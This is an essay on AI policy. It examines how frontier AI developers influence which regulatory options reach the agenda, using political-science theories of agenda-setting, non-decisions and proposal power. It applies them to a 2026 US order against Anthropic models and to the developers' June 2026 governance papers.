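# How frontier AI developers shape the options considered in AI policy debates

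## Agenda-setting, non-decisions and why they matter for AI policy

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also take part in making the rules for those models by publishing policy papers, offering bill text to legislators, lobbying, funding campaigns and helping write technical standards. This work may influence which problems and solutions receive official attention, an effect political scientists call agenda-setting. Officials lack the time and staff to weigh every possible measure, so they seriously consider only a few and must choose from those.

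### Ways to stop a dangerous model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Center for AI Safety, in *AISN #75*, described as significantly more capable than the company's earlier releases. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the order. Anthropic called it an "export controls directive", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Export controls are rules that restrict foreign access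 to sensitive goods and technology.

An export order is an odd tool for the job, and a government that wants to be able to stop a dangerous model has other choices:

- A licence: the developer needs official approval before release, so an undecided official keeps the model off the market.
- A court order: officials who think a model dangerous take their evidence to a judge, and the developer can contest it.
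- Liability: nobody blocks the release, but people whom the model harms can sue, which gives the developer a reason to hold back a risky model.
- An audit: outsiders check the developer's tests and safeguards. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, favour constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify in this way.
- Disclosure: the developer publishes what it tested and what it found, and leaves others to react.
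- No special rule: general law applies, and the developer decides.

Serious people support or oppose each of these, often for reasons that are not commercial. Conner argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (2026) that the United States already has licensing in practice, under a framework that the administration has not released. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle thinks it unclear whether model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licence for them. Londono worries in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Anthropic said in June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "that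 is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order against its models did not follow such a process. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) has the full statement.

Suppose a legislative committee passes a disclosure bill over a developer's objections. Some months earlier, the committee's staff had sketched a licensing requirement but shelved it because they thought the developer would fight it to the end. The developer lost the smaller contest over disclosure but won the larger one over licensing, and only the loss left a record. Defeating a proposal publicly and keeping one off the agenda therefore need different evidence. California offers a clear example of the first. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the governor's veto of a broad AI bill to "intense lobbying" by technology companies. Whether or not lobbying was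 decisive, the bill had reached the governor's desk, so both the proposal and its defeat were public.

### Choosing the conflict

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the classic statement that the unseen contest matters more. "[T]he definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power," he wrote in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of his book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). He had used almost the same words in his 1957 address *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*.

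Schattschneider starts from the fact that a population can split along many different lines. A split between rich and poor puts the urban and rural poor on the same side, while a split between town and country sets them against each other. Each split therefore produces a different majority. Big conflicts also interfere with each other, because a faction cannot stay united in one while its members oppose each other in another. A group that expects to lose the current conflict therefore has a strong reason to start a different one. He thought this tactic was more dangerous to any faction than a frontal attack.

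Something similar happened in the days after the June order. Anthropic wanted to argue about whether one narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting a model past its safety restrictions, justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In a post that Reason reprinted, the journalist Ben Smith found it striking how much the White House's allies were treating the matter as a culture war rather than a technical question. Engineers can, at least in principle, settle the technical question, but in a culture war people take sides according to what they think of the company. In this case the government's allies changed what the conflict was about, so developers are far from the only people who try to do this.

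Schattschneider also argued that legislatures, agencies and parties all have procedures that favour certain disputes over others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the "mobilization of bias". The surest way to prevent a conflict, he thought, is to provide no arena for it, or no public body with the power to act. A demand that an independent authority approve each new AI model does not get far in a country without such an authority, even if nobody votes it down.

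### The second face of power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a criticism of how their colleagues measured power. The leading method was Robert Dahl's. In his study of New Haven, Dahl recorded, for each decision, who had initiated the alternatives that were finally adopted, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and whose own proposals had been turned down. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Bachrach and Baratz replied in 1962 that this method captures only one of power's two faces, because a group also has power when it keeps troublesome matters from coming up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this nondecision-making, "the practice of limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues".

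A non-decision is the suppression of a demand or option before it reaches a formal decision. A minister who studies a licensing scheme and rejects it has instead made a decision, and people can ask her for her reasons. Bachrach and Baratz used the term somewhat more broadly in their 1970 book, to include demands that are suppressed before anyone voices them, kept hidden, or blocked before they reach the decision-making body, as well as demands that officials thwart while carrying out a decision.

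Their best example comes from a rural town that its researchers called Springdale. School administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that the town held rural values, settled everything by unanimous vote and had few professionals in leadership posts. Nobody had ruled against them, but they kept quiet because they foresaw what would happen if they spoke. The most common way for an option to disappear without a trace is this kind of anticipated reaction, in which an official chooses not to raise an option because he or she expects a powerful actor to resist it.

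Bachrach and Baratz took the idea of anticipated reactions from Carl Friedrich and used it to warn researchers. A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will often succeed in passing them, but we can learn little about presidential power from that success. Similarly, a developer that gets everything it asks for may be strong, or it may ask only for what legislators were ready to give. If officials propose only what developers will tolerate, the two sides will appear to agree for years. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz added the *mis*anticipated reaction, in which someone gives way to a wish the other party never had or a threat it never meant to carry out. If Anthropic's public statement reflects its real position, an official would have made this mistake by dropping the power to block a release on the assumption that every frontier developer would oppose it.

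The 1963 article also draws distinctions that later writers on corporate influence could have used more. Bachrach and Baratz use the word "power" only when A and B disagree and B gives way for fear that A will take away something B values more than the point in dispute. They call it influence when B changes course without any threat, for instance out of respect for A; authority when B complies because the demand is reasonable by B's own standards; and manipulation, which they class as a kind of force, when B does not realize that anyone is demanding anything. Their example is a hypothetical Southern town where people obey a federal court's desegregation order for different reasons. Local officials fear a contempt charge and shopkeepers fear a boycott. Some moderates think the ruling is right, while others think it is wrong but respect the court. Some residents follow the people they look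 up to, and most conform without giving the matter any thought.

A legislative aide might drop a licensing requirement from her draft bill after meeting with a developer's staff. She might fear that the company will fund an opponent's campaign at the next election, she might be a little dazzled by its scientists, or the staff might have correctly shown her that no agency could carry out the tests her draft required. Each case leaves one fewer policy option under consideration, but the third is a good reason to include companies in the discussion, while the first is a good reason for suspicion. The aide may not know which reason led her to drop the requirement. Bachrach and Baratz acknowledge that when people comply from mixed motives, they often cannot honestly say why they did so.

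Political economists later built formal models of how much influence an actor gains by controlling the proposal. Matthew Crenson studied non-decisions empirically in his 1971 work on air pollution in American cities, and critics have disputed ever since whether researchers can observe something that did not happen.

### Shaping what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that Bachrach and Baratz defined power too narrowly. They recognised power only where there was a grievance, open or hidden, and presumed a genuine consensus where an investigator found none. Lukes argued that A may also have power over B by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants", which leaves no grievance to find. He thought this could happen through ordinary means such as control of information, the mass media and schooling. He called it the third dimension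 of power, after winning decisions and controlling the agenda.

In AI policy, this could happen to an official who has only ever read about model safety in terms of tests that developers design and run on their own models. She would assume that safety work consists of such tests, so it would not occur to her to want developers licensed, and no one would have to talk her out of it. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a roughly similar claim, that technology corporations hold so much "ontological, normative, and epistemological power" over generative AI that they affect how everyone understands its safety. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. If so, the company tried to shape opinion, but more evidence would be needed to show that an official's mind changed, and that it changed against the official's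 interests or the public's.

Lukes's critics have always objected to that last step. Nelson Polsby had objected to such reasoning a decade before Lukes, in an argument with theorists of class. He argued that if analysts may assign people "real" interests, they can attribute any disagreement to false consciousness, and no evidence could count against the theory. Lukes thought that claims about real interests could rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute. But in the second edition of 2005, he wrote that he had been mistaken to define power as affecting others contrary to their interests, because power is a capacity that may go unused, and the powerful can also advance the interests of others. On this revised view, a developer can exercise power by shaping what officials want even when the public benefits, for example by making officials worry about a danger they had not heard of.

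### The agenda and the list of alternatives

The three accounts so far do not separate the subjects that get attention from the responses that get considered. A subject can have everyone's attention while only a couple of responses to it are considered. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people in and around the US federal government, makes this distinction. It defines the agenda as the list of subjects to which officials and those close to them pay serious attention at a given time, and the alternatives as the courses of action they seriously consider for one of those subjects. Different people tend to control the two lists. Presidents, prominent legislators and the press put subjects on the agenda. The alternatives come mostly from specialists out of public view, such as researchers, civil servants, legislative staff and interest-group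 analysts. These specialists circulate and revise their ideas for years until a crisis or a change of government opens what Kingdon called a policy window, when officials choose from the proposals that are ready.

Later scholars have applied the scheme to stages after agenda-setting, and in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg count this among the main advances of the past decade. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) divides "policy entrepreneurs", people who push an idea and wait for their chance, into visible ones such as lobbyists and hidden ones such as academics and analysts.

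The events of June 2026 fit Kingdon's distinction between agendas and alternatives well. The recall put the stopping of AI models firmly on the agenda, but it did not bring the policy options under consideration into public view. Four months later, Conner still listed as open questions which models the administration's framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

### The developers and what officials need from them

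A frontier developer can influence both of Kingdon's lists. Its chief executive can put a subject on the agenda with one announcement, and its researchers and policy staff belong to the specialist community that works out the alternatives. Officials depend on these specialists because the company sees a model's abilities before anyone else does and knows how it trained the model. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026, the company itself declared the model too dangerous for public release, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The US executive order that preceded the June recall tries to reduce this dependence by calling for a framework under which developers could give the government secure access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release, but the framework is voluntary. According to *Law Proofing the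 Future* (2026), such an industry is hard to supervise because innovation is fast, companies know much more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in few hands.

AI companies are rivals with different interests, and a rule that costs one of them money may benefit another. A firm that publishes its model weights has more to lose from a licensing requirement for weights than a firm that only sells access to its models. Their public positions differ too. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint as their power grows, and cites their present lobbying as a sign of this. Yet Anthropic has called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety reported, which adds an option to the policy debate. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks for published safety frameworks, a system card (a document on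 a model's abilities and risks) with each covered release and a risk report at least every six months. It also calls transparency alone "not sufficient" and opposes giving developers any legal immunity in return for compliance. These positions don't show what Anthropic does in private meetings, and the company may well profit from rules that it already follows. Any developer's published position is evidence of what it wants officials to hear, but its private conduct and motives have to be established from other evidence.

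### How capture differs

People who worry about these companies usually speak of regulatory capture. In a 2006 review that *Law Proofing the Future* relies on, Ernesto Dal Bó defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad definition covers nearly all of politics. A definition between the two is more useful for AI: capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. A regulator who hears from one side every day may simply come to share its views.

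Narrowing the menu of policy options is different from capture, and either can happen without the other. If legislators never consider a licence because their staff expect a fight, the menu is shorter even though there is no agency yet to capture. A legislature could also debate every item on the list above in public for two years and create a licensing authority that is then captured, hiring from the companies, borrowing their tests and approving whatever they submit. Anyone who alleges capture is saying that the public lost out, so they need some view of the public interest. The claim that a developer narrowed the menu is about causes, and can be true even if the missing option was a bad one.

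Fear of regulatory capture can also narrow the options considered. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues against a central AI regulator partly because frontier firms could come to wield great influence over it. The paper identifies a further problem in other groups with something to lose from AI, such as universities, health care, lawyers and media companies. The worry is reasonable, but an official who accepts it rules out licensing to keep the companies from controlling it, and some of those companies may welcome that.

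### What a claim of narrowing must show

Anyone who claims that a developer narrowed the options in a policy debate has to show that an option was available, that it left the debate or never entered it, and that the developer's conduct, or the expectation of that conduct, helped cause this.

An option should count as available only if there was already a draft, a proposal in a consultation, a law in another country or a precedent in another industry, and officials had the means to act on it. Without this requirement, almost anything a government did not consider could be called a suppressed option.

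An option counts as absent only if policymakers do not seriously consider it. The California veto does not meet this test, because both chambers passed the bill before the governor rejected it. The veto might still bear on a later case. If legislators who remember it leave the stronger provisions out of their next bill, those provisions will be absent through anticipated reaction. The memory of earlier lobbying will have kept them out without any new lobbying.

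Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. A proposal to license model weights might disappear because a developer lobbied against it, but also because lawyers doubted that it would survive a First Amendment challenge, because no agency had the staff, or because the officials in charge dislike licences on principle. Often several of these are true at once. The developer need not be the only cause, but the evidence has to show that the option would have had a noticeably better chance of being considered without the developer's influence. If the alleged cause is an expectation, the evidence also has to show that officials actually held it and that it concerned this company or companies like it. It is not enough to show that the company is powerful and the option is missing.

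The June recall shows that the test can come out in a company's favour. A statutory process for blocking unsafe models was an available option, in the sense that the developer most affected had publicly asked for one, but the government used an unpublished export order instead. Whether officials ever seriously considered the statute is unknown. The developer's public conduct is a poor explanation for the absence of a process it had asked for, so the search for a cause has to start with the administration or with other companies.

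## How the power to propose shapes the result

Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives the supreme instrument of power, but he did not work out how much that power affects the result, or when. Romer and Rosenthal worked this out for one simple setting in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In many American school districts at the time, officials proposed a budget that residents could only accept or reject. The policy that applies if a proposal fails is called the reversion point. In these districts the law set it, for example at the previous year's spending or at zero.

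The worse the reversion point is for voters, the more spending officials can get them to approve. One of Romer and Rosenthal's examples is a highway department that wants to spend as much as it can on replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is sound, voters will pay for a modest replacement or none. If it is bad enough, they will approve a new one that they all think is too expensive, because the only alternative is the old bridge.

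### A worked example

A scale from 0 to 10 can represent the possible AI laws, where 0 means no special rules and 10 means the strictest rules anyone has in mind. The numbers that follow are made up to show the logic and don't describe any real bill, company or legislator.

One legislator decides. Her ideal point, *m*, is 6, and she judges every law by its distance from 6, whether it is too lax or too strict. The reversion point, *q*, is 1, because existing law asks very little of developers. She accepts a proposal *x* if it is no farther from her ideal than existing law is:

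|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

Suppose existing law is 5 points away from a policymaker's ideal, so she will accept any proposal from 1 to the top of the scale. If a company whose own ideal is 3 has the sole right to propose, it proposes 3 and she accepts.

The legislator is better off by her own standard, and nobody has threatened or deceived her. But if an advocacy group with an ideal of 9 had held the right to propose, the same legislator would have accepted 9 under the same existing law, a six-point difference due entirely to who wrote the proposal.

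Now suppose the states pass their own laws and raise *q* to 5. Existing law is then 1 point from the legislator's ideal, so she will accept only proposals from 5 to 7. The best outcome the company can get is 5, which it gets by proposing nothing.

The company next proposes a federal bill that overrides the state laws. The legislator values having a single national rule at 1.5 points. A federal law at 3.5 is 2.5 points from her ideal, but uniformity offsets 1.5 of those points, so she is exactly as well off as she is under the state laws. In the model, an indifferent legislator votes yes, so the bill passes. She would much prefer a uniform law at 6, but no one has proposed it.

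Without the uniformity bonus, the company's best result depends on the reversion point as follows.

| Reversion point | Proposals the legislator accepts | Company's best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 6 | only 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 3 |

The bottom rows show that a legislator stuck with a law much stricter than she wants is nearly as easy to bargain with as one who has hardly any law. The company gains when she dislikes the reversion point, whether she finds it too strict or too lax.

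### What a company gains

The model implies that a company gains from writing the text that legislators vote on. It also gains from lowering the reversion point when that point lies between its own ideal and the legislator's. In the example, the company gains two points by lowering *q* from 5 to 3. To gain as much by persuasion, it would have to move the legislator's ideal from 6 to 4.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the fallback and that it is "not subject to the setter's control". This assumption fits AI policy badly because a developer can lobby against a state bill, challenge a state law in court or support a federal bill to override it. The developer may therefore be able to influence both the fallback and the proposal.

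Romer and Rosenthal also warned that a bill then before Congress, which looked like a check on spending, might strengthen federal agencies. It would have required a review of federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They reasoned that few legislators would let an important programme lapse, and that the agencies would write the proposals for renewing it. An expiry date in an AI law could have the same effect, because legislators unwilling to let the law lapse would have to bargain with whoever drafted its replacement.

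The third source of gain is bundling, which attaches something the legislator wants, such as uniformity, to something she does not. Attaching an AI provision to a spending bill whose failure would close government offices puts even more pressure on her, because a vote against the provision is then also a vote for the closure. Bundles can't be placed on a single line, and the theory for policies with many parts is less reassuring to legislators. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali et al., 2023) traces that theory to Richard McKelvey, whose 1976 work showed how far an agenda-setter could lead a majority through a series of votes.

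This suggests that a developer content with weak existing law will wait until the states act before asking Congress for a federal statute. But a developer that sincerely thought fifty different sets of state rules unworkable would do the same, so the timing of the request is weak evidence of its motive.

### When legislators can change the text

The company's advantage depends on its bill not being amended. Suppose existing law is at 1, the company's bill is at its ideal point of 3, and any member may offer amendments. A member moves to replace 3 with 6, and the legislator gladly agrees. The company is now worse off than if it had proposed nothing, since 6 is three points from its ideal and the old law was only two points away. Shor and Kistner (2023), in *Comparing Leviathans*, describe the same danger for a majority party that brings a bill to the floor without a "closed rule", which forbids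 amendments.

Members of the US House of Representatives often vote on bills under nearly take-it-or-leave-it terms. The Rules Committee writes a special rule for a bill, which can fix the base text and limit amendments (Oleszek, 2024, *Special Rules in the House of Representatives*). These rules have become much more restrictive. According to Wolfensberger, a congressional scholar, 44% of them allowed open amendment in 1993–94 and 9% were closed to amendments. By late May 2024, 56% of the rules in the 2023–24 Congress were closed and the rest were "structured", which means that the committee chose which amendments could be offered. The House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) counted 95 measures under closed rules in 2025, a record for a single year. As the minority, they had reason to complain, but their count fits the longer trend.

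Party leaders, not companies, hold this power. A developer's draft benefits from a closed rule only if a sponsor introduces it and the leadership adopts it as the base text, and leaders have their own policy preferences. Members can also sometimes bypass the leadership. Under a structured rule, the committee gives preference to amendments with at least 20 supporters from each party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*.

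The Senate is a worse fit, because it has no equivalent of the House Rules Committee and gives its minority more power. State legislatures vary. Shor and Kistner note that bills in the California Assembly come up for a vote in the order they leave committee, so the majority cannot move its favourites to the front.

Assuming a single legislator is a less serious simplification. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that she can represent the median member of a voting body, provided the proposer learns only whether the proposal passed. If a second chamber or a governor can also block the proposal, it must fall within the range that all of them would accept.

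The assumption that the proposer makes only one offer is more troublesome. A legislator can vote down 3 this year in the hope of seeing 5 next year, and President Obama once returned a bill to Congress with a message that he would sign a corrected version. Ali and colleagues find that repeated offers can remove nearly all of the proposer's power or leave it intact. The proposer keeps its power when it wants a big change but offers a small one first. Only legislators who want little change accept the small offer, so a refusal reveals that the legislator wants more, and the proposer then has no reason to soften the next offer.

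### When somebody else can write a bill

If the advocacy group can also propose a bill, the company's proposal of 3 no longer wins. The group offers 8, which is closer to 6, and the company answers with 4.5. If drafting costs nothing, the two sides keep making offers until they reach 6. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between proposers would move the result all the way to 6.

Drafting takes work. *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism* (Hirsch 2024) quotes a presidential staffer who told Kingdon, "There's tremendous detail in the work." *Policy-Development Monopolies* (Hirsch and Shotts 2018) considers a case in which only one actor, such as an agency or a well-funded interest group, can write a high-quality proposal. That actor gets much of the agenda-setter's power without any formal right to it. Suppose the company's bill at 3 contains definitions that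 engineers can apply and tests that an agency could run, and the legislator values these at 2 points. A rival's rough draft at 4.5 is closer to her ideal, but she picks the company's bill because its quality outweighs the extra distance.

This argument assumes that the quality of one proposal can't be transferred to another, which is only partly true of statutes. Legislative staff can copy a company's definitions and then tighten its thresholds without the company's agreement, but the company's knowledge of how its models behave is harder to copy.

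Hirsch and Shotts suggest that legislatures build their own drafting capacity, delegate to an agent with the opposite bias, or encourage rival drafters. They apply the model to lobbying in state legislatures with term limits, where members leave before they can learn much. Their earlier *Competitive Policy Development* (2015) found that rivalry helps the decision-maker most when the rivals' preferences are far apart, since each then works hardest to keep the other from winning.

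Rivals in AI policy are seldom equal. Hirsch's 2024 paper examines unequal rivals, such as a business group facing a poorly funded public interest organisation. The weaker side often drops out, and the stronger side writes a bill that is more extreme but also much better made. The decision-maker can end up better off, which complicates criticism of corporate lobbying. She benefits because the weaker side might return with a serious bill if the stronger one became careless. Without that possibility, the stronger side has a drafting monopoly, and she gains little. Both situations can produce a single serious bill, so counting drafts would not distinguish them.

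### When nobody is sure what a law will do

In the worked example, a law written at 3 works like a 3, but a real AI law written at 3 might work like a 1 because developers find a way around it, or like a 6 because an agency reads it broadly. *Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty* (Callander and McCarty 2023) adds this kind of risk to the model. Legislators become warier of any change, so existing law survives in cases where everyone would prefer something else. The proposer's power shrinks, and it is greatest when existing law is moderately bad, whereas in the original model it grows steadily as existing law gets worse. Uncertainty also removes the legislator's guarantee in the original model that, however bad existing law is, she never ends up with anything worse for her than the proposer's ideal.

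The developer is often less uncertain than the legislator, and this can work against both of them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows why. In its model, a proposer knows a set of workable policies and offers one. The responder may be unable to evaluate the offer, and she knows that the proposer may have picked it to suit himself. In an example with eight workable policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge the offer, the proposer offers a policy that is good for both sides about 84% of the time. But a responder who cannot judge the offer accepts it only about 17% of the time, and only 34% of proposals pass overall.

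Ali and colleagues use this to explain why lobby groups put so much effort into educating regulators, even though a better-informed regulator can spot a self-serving proposal more easily. An honest technical briefing can therefore serve the company that gives it. They also consider a proposer who must offer a range of policies. Both sides can gain if the range is broad compared with what the proposer knows to be workable, but a narrow range can do worse than a single proposal. For example, three versions of a disclosure rule from one developer would not reassure a legislator who suspected that the developer had left out a workable licence.

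A proposer who decides what to test can use evidence for its own advantage rather than to educate. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), a proposer who expects enough disagreement does best by revealing part of the picture through a test with two possible results, which increases its power over the agenda. If it expects the two sides to be fairly close, it gains nothing by revealing anything.

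### When a bill never gets a hearing

Stopping a proposal is easier than writing one. Suppose existing law is at 1 and a member introduces a bill at 6, exactly what the median legislator wants. The committee chair, like the company, prefers 3. Existing law is two points from his preference and the bill is three, so he never schedules a hearing. The law stays at 1, although a majority would have voted for almost any change. Political scientists call this negative agenda power, or gatekeeping.

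Blocking yields 1 for the company, compared with 3 from proposing, but it requires no draft or majority, only a chair who agrees with the company or wants to avoid the trouble. The value of blocking also depends on the reversion point, *q*. Once the states have raised *q* to 5, blocking a federal bill leaves the company at 5, and a friendly chair in Congress cannot help it get down to 3.5.

Gatekeeping is common in American legislatures but hard to study, because most blocked bills never get a vote. Shor and Kistner collected more than a million state bills from 2011 to 2023, and the typical bill died without a vote. Majority parties lost about 1.2% of state votes to coalitions of the minority party and majority dissidents, compared with less than 0.5% of final votes on bills in Congress. These low rates suggest that leaders keep most unwelcome bills off the floor, but they could also mean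 that few such bills had enough support to pass.

Thieme, in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, used lobbying records in place of the missing votes on bills that never reached the floor. Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin record which organisations support or oppose a bill whether or not it reaches the floor, so he could estimate where existing policy stood for those bills too. He found substantial evidence of gatekeeping.

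Interest groups can also help a bill advance when most of the majority party opposes it. Kistner and Shor (2025), in *Opening the Gates*, studied such bills in three states. In Colorado and Montana, where the majority controls which bills advance, the bills were more likely to pass when more groups supported them. In Nebraska, which they treat as having no gatekeeping, they found no significant effect. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the Nebraska estimate, based on 197 bills, is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Colorado's, and because Thieme found gatekeeping in a set of states that included Nebraska.

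The power to block a proposal is rarely absolute. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, surveyed governmental institutions and concluded that formal, written rights to block a proposal outright are "rare or nonexistent". Most gatekeepers depend on custom and on colleagues who don't want a fight. In the House, a majority of members can sign a discharge petition to force a bill out of committee, and Jackman (2016) argues that even the threat of one weakens the leadership's control. A closed rule, which bans amendments, can also provoke a petition. Representative Nancy Mace thought the closed rule on a Republican health bill may have pushed a handful of her colleagues to sign a successful petition on insurance subsidies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members Power to Change Bills*. A committee chair can therefore block an AI bill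 most safely when few members care enough about it to sign a petition.

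## Defining the problem through policy papers, safety frameworks and evidence

Somebody has to decide what problem an AI bill should solve before anyone can propose, amend or block it, and frontier developers put a lot of work into that question. In June 2026 three of them published plans for American AI law within about three weeks: OpenAI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic in its *Advanced AI Framework*, and Google in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

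Two days after OpenAI's paper came out, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law, as Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. They must have written most of it before any of the three papers appeared, so similarities between the draft and the papers are poor evidence that the papers influenced the draft. The companies may still have made the same points in private months earlier.

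### How a policy paper narrows the choice

A policy paper identifies a harm, then the companies that a law should cover, then the instrument, and each choice limits the next.

Anthropic builds its proposed duties around four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI lists nearly the same risks and emphasizes "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors. Google's proposed frontier rules cover only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not loss of control. For everyday uses of AI, Google prefers existing law, with additions such as federal rules on children's chatbots and on watermarks.

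Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to this division. He argues that existing law generally depends on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, and that much of the harm from AI has none of these. Chatbots that summarise a local newspaper's reporting can reduce its readership and advertising without clearly copying any one article. A manager's software may rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals without any single decision looking unlawful. Google gives everyday AI about twice as many pages as frontier AI but proposes a new regulator only for frontier AI, so a legislator who accepts the division has already accepted that the regulator will not cover everyday AI.

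The next choice is which developers to cover. Anthropic would cover those that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train their models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher, and later replace it with a test of what the model can do. OpenAI gives no number, and Lehane says only that the rules should reach "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier.

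Neither threshold is stricter for every developer, although Anthropic's looks stricter. Anthropic's rule would cover a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and earns $2 billion from AI, but Google's starting rule would not. The reverse is true of a developer that uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $100 million and spends $600 million on research. Anthropic and Google would almost certainly fall under either rule, so the choice of threshold determines which of their competitors are also covered. That gives each company a commercial interest in where it is set. There are also legitimate reasons to disagree about the threshold, because training compute is a poor measure of danger and revenue is a worse one.

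Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* lists other triggers, including how well a model finds software vulnerabilities in tests and how many commercial users it has. A threshold based on users would cover widely used products that are far from the frontier. That would undo the companies' choice of which harm to address, which may be why none of the three starts with one.

Before the paper discusses policy instruments, it has defined the problem as a catastrophe and the regulated group as a few laboratories. Tests, audits and reports on individual models fit that problem well. Critics of the industry propose different measures. For example, Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* calls for outright bans on the worst abuses, testing before release, limits on the data that companies may collect and reuse, and strong antitrust enforcement. Testing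 before release fits most easily into a frontier safety law. The other measures address harms that the companies' frontier proposals set aside at the start.

The papers also supply terms for the debate. OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first and Congress then turns them into a national one. An official who adopts the phrase has partly accepted that a state law is a draft for Congress and should give way once Congress acts. But companies borrow terms from legislation too. Anthropic recommends a definition of "catastrophic risk" in line with the one in California's SB 53, a 2025 law, so a phrase that appears in both a company's paper and a later bill may have come from the California legislature.

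### Three papers side by side

The table lists the main instruments in the June papers. "Omits" means the company does not propose the measure, which is weaker evidence of opposition than an explicit rejection.

| Instrument | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Proposes | Proposes | Proposes |
| Outside review | Proposes; evaluators publish their findings | Proposes yearly audits and periodic technical assessments | Proposes yearly audits with confidential reports |
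| Government testing before release | Omits as a duty | Proposes for the most capable models | Proposes early access to some models |
| Power to block a release | Proposes, with a choice of designs | Rejects | Omits |
| Licence for each model | Omits; suggests licences for evaluators | Rejects | Omits |
| Incident reporting | Proposes, within 15 days | Proposes | Supports, with few details |
| Whistleblower protection | Proposes | Proposes | Omits |
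| Liability for harm | Rejects immunity for firms that comply | Rejects blanket immunity | Omits for frontier models |
| Overriding state law | Only if federal law matches its strongest proposals | Proposes, for the same frontier risks | Wants a federal lead; no explicit request |
| Antitrust enforcement | Omits | Omits | Omits |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about stopping a release, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on OpenAI's plan.

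Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the testing requirement would have little effect if Congress underfunded CAISI. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly first and to add new duties only as CAISI becomes able to carry them out.

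Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, liked this design partly because testing by a civilian agency, mostly on unclassified terms, "is the way to ensure it does not become a licensing regime". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

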